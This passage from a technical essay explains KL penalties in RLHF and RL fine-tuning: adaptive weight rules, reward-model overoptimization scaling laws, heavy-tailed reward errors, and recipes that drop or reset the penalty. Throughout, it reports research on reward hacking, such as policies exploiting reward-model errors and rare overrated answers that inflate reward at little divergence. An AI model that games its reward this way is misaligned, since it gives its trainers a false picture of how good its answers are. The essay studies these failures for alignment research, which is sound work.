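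The main difference from the evolutionary case is that the KL penalty measures its target indirectly. In a knapsack problem, the designer wants to avoid excess weight, and the program measures it directly. In RLHF, the designer wants to avoid answers that the reward model overrates, but has no direct measure of them, so the penalty uses KL divergence as a proxy. This is reasonable because the reward model has usually learned from the reference model's answers and should be less reliable on very different ones. But a divergence of zero would mean that the model had learned nothing, and the penalty does not discourage the model from keeping flaws that the reference model already has.

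The KL penalty is better at keeping text fluent than at controlling its content. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone. Without the penalty, the model produced strings of repeated words. In another run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, but training still kept the model close to natural language. Human raters had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only explicit text, fluently and regardless of the prompt.

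### Adjusting the weight by feedback

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, a widely used way of updating a policy, and described a feedback rule for $b$. After each update, the program measures the divergence between the old policy and the new one. It halves $b$ if the divergence is below the target divided by 1.5 and doubles $b$ if the divergence is above 1.5 times the target. In the paper's experiments, this rule performed worse than clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio in one update. Both methods compare the policy with its own recent version, so they limit how much it changes in each update but not how much it changes over the whole of training.

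Ziegler and colleagues wanted to control the total distance from the original model, because runs with the same $b$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. Their rule is

$$b_{t+1} = b_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the excess over the target as a fraction of the target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2. The weight therefore changes by at most 2% per update and needs 35 updates to double. For positive stories they set the target at 10 nats. That is a generous allowance, since a model could spend it by always giving a kind of answer that the reference model gives once in 22,000 attempts.

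Bean and Hadj-Alouane's rule, which reacts only to feasibility, kept overshooting in the knapsack problem because the best set of items changes abruptly at certain penalty weights. With the KL penalty, the optimal policy changes smoothly with $b$, so a controller is more likely to settle. It can also adjust $b$ automatically if the scale of the rewards changes.

But the controller regulates only the stand-in, the KL divergence. With a target of 1 nat, the example above would settle near $b = 1.25$, with the flaw in 36% of answers. The divergence would then be on target, so the controller would make no further adjustment.

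Researchers still use such rules. *ReNCE* (2026), a method for training mathematical reasoning, adopts Ziegler and colleagues' scheme with a starting weight of 0.001 and a target divergence of 0.01 from the previous policy. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) combines adaptive control with a death penalty on whole training runs, discarding any that end with a divergence above 20 nats, because larger divergences tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

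### When a higher reward makes answers worse

How much departure is too much? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Its judgments served as training data for smaller proxy reward models. Gao and colleagues then trained language models to raise the proxy's score and tracked the gold score, which first rose and then fell. They called the harm from optimizing too far overoptimization, and fitted the gold score with the curve

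$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}.$$

For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 20 nats and returns to its starting level at 148 nats.

The KL penalty did not improve this curve, since in runs with different penalty weights the gold score depended only on the divergence the policy had reached. A penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as early stopping would have. At a given divergence, it also raised the proxy score without raising the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, where PPO's clipping still limited each update. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings, so it does not prove that KL penalties are useless in general.

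More preference data for the proxy raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. A larger language model benefited less from the training but did not overoptimize more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. However, a safe divergence for one training method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. Picking the best of 1,000 sampled answers produces a divergence of only about 5.9 nats, while reinforcement learning needed far more divergence both to raise the gold score and to lower it.

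Later work found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the curve from 2022 fitted the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats Gao and colleagues' experiments as its closest precedent, but notes that they found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, which is what a developer can most easily buy more of.

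### Rare answers with enormous rewards

The penalty can fail more completely if the reward model occasionally makes huge errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that a reference answer gets a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, purely through error. A policy can copy the reference model almost always and give one of these overrated answers with probability $1/t$. This raises the average reward by about 1 or more, and the divergence shrinks as $t$ grows:

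- With $t = 100$, the policy gives such answers 1% of the time, at a cost of 0.082 nats.
- With $t = 10{,}000$, it gives them 0.01% of the time, at a cost of 0.0017 nats.

The same is true of larger gains, so a policy can reach any average reward with almost no divergence while its answers are no better than before. The formula for the optimum also fails, because $Z$ is infinite for every $b$.

The penalty works much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, the true quality of the optimal policy's answers grows without limit as $b$ approaches zero, provided that quality has no upper bound. The scores from two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised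 the average reward by less than 0.03, so this particular exploit was not worthwhile.

By the theorem, catastrophic policies exist when errors are heavy-tailed, but training won't necessarily find them. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since a reward model's errors probably depend on the kind of answer. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of RLHF. As a safeguard, they suggest a bounded or light-tailed reward, which limits how much reward an exploit can get instead of increasing the penalty on it.

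Laidlaw and colleagues proposed measuring the departure by comparing the situations that two policies lead to, instead of their choices of action. Kwa and colleagues reply that KL divergence has the same weakness when applied to situations. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) considers alternatives that preserve the variety of a model's answers, including $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which swaps the two policies. In the two-answer example, raising the flaw from 1% to 60% gives a divergence of 0.86 nats under the swapped version instead of 2.09. Abandoning the other answer completely gives an infinite divergence instead of 4.6 nats. The swapped version is therefore better at preserving old answers than at keeping out a new flaw.

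The swap also matters for training by gradients. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyzes a model that may decline to answer and loses points for wrong answers. If answering loses points on average, training lowers the probability of answering, and the penalty should pull it back. The slope of the usual penalty, with respect to the log-odds of answering, is

$$p(1-p)\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right),$$

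where $p$ is the current probability of answering and $p_0$ the reference probability. With $p_0 = 99\%$, the slope is 0.091 when $p$ has fallen to 1%, and only 0.0014 at 0.01%. The divergence itself is about 4.5 nats in both cases. A tournament would still compare candidates by that large charge, but gradient training follows the slope, which has nearly vanished. Under the swapped version the slope stays close to 1.

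### Recipes that drop or reset the penalty

Some training recipes for reasoning models dropped the KL penalty, because a program can often check a mathematical answer without a learned reward model. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the penalty, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, so the restriction is unnecessary. Its reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, which is meant to keep the model from exploiting a reward model.

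*DAPO* scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for a basic version of GRPO, the method it modifies. The list of improvements attributes this gain to five other changes and gives no figure for dropping the KL term. One of the five is a classical exterior penalty on answer length, which a program can count directly, unlike overrated quality. The penalty is zero for answers up to 16,384 tokens and rises linearly to 1 at 20,480. Adding it to two of the other changes raised the score from 38% to 41%.

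*UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training models to give very long answers, also removes the KL term. Such recipes usually still clip their updates. In *KLip-PPO*, Colletti and Holzinger (2026) show that PPO's clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty whose weight varies from sample to sample. But this implicit penalty again applies to the change from the previous policy, so many small steps can still take the model far from where it started.

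Other experiments found that removing the term does harm, though mostly for reasons other than an exploited reward:

- Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a model with a trillion parameters. In a test on a 104-billion-parameter version, training without the penalty ended in collapse. The programs that generate answers and update the model disagreed more and more about the probabilities, the answers lost their variety, and the reward crashed. A weight of only 0.0001, in their main setup, accompanied stable training.
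- In *Translation with Thought* (2026), which trains models to reason before translating, a weight of zero gave shorter and less informative output. Weights of 0.001 and 0.005 did best, and 0.02 or more slightly reduced quality.
- *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies rewards based on a model's own confidence. A weight of 0.005 moderately reduced collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

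After retraining the base model on selected answers, Tang and colleagues dropped the KL penalty for their second stage because they thought it would then restrict exploration unnecessarily. Scores rose further, but this stage also changed how the loss treats long answers, so removing the penalty may not have caused the gain.

Some of the disagreement may come from how programs estimate the divergence from sampled answers. An estimate can be right on average while its gradient is wrong. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared several versions of the penalty in training a 7-billion-parameter model, all with a weight of 0.1. Versions with correct gradients always did better than a biased version that adds the K3 estimator to the loss. A poor result with a KL penalty may therefore be partly due to its estimator.

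One compromise is to keep the penalty but update the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL term increasingly dominated long training runs and slowed learning, so it periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), says that standard training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps for this reason. Tang and colleagues also replaced their reference model every 400 steps in the first stage.

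After each reset, the penalty no longer counts earlier departures. If training reached the optimum every time, two rounds at $b = 2$ would multiply the reference probabilities by $e^{r/2}$ twice, which is the same as one round at $b = 1$. The flawed answer would go from 1% to 11%, then to 60%, and after four rounds to 99.6%. Repeated resets thus have the same effect as lowering the penalty weight over time, the opposite of the rising weights in evolutionary search.

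In practice, training stops short of each optimum, and the route it takes can affect the resulting policy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that resets led to policies on which the reward model was more accurate. They attribute this to resets favoring flat regions, where small changes in the policy hardly affect the reward. If true quality changes gradually, a narrow peak in the reward may reflect an error in the reward model.

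Ackermann and colleagues therefore replaced the KL penalty with a direct penalty on the size of the reward's gradient. In their tests, this did better than a KL penalty whether the reward came from a learned model, a rule or a language model acting as a judge. It also reduced the trained model's tendency to concentrate on the required answer format in rule-checked mathematics, so even rule-based rewards can be exploited. The gradient's size is still only a proxy for the reward's accuracy, however, and they acknowledge that their theory does not rule out a reward that is wrong over a wide, flat region.

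*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead narrows what the KL term covers. The term is meant to preserve how the reference model distributes its probability among correct answers, while leaving the total probability of being correct free to change. In a test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing the term that preserves existing abilities caused pronounced forgetting in mathematics. The narrower penalty is closer to what the designer wants to protect, but it requires a way to tell which answers are correct.
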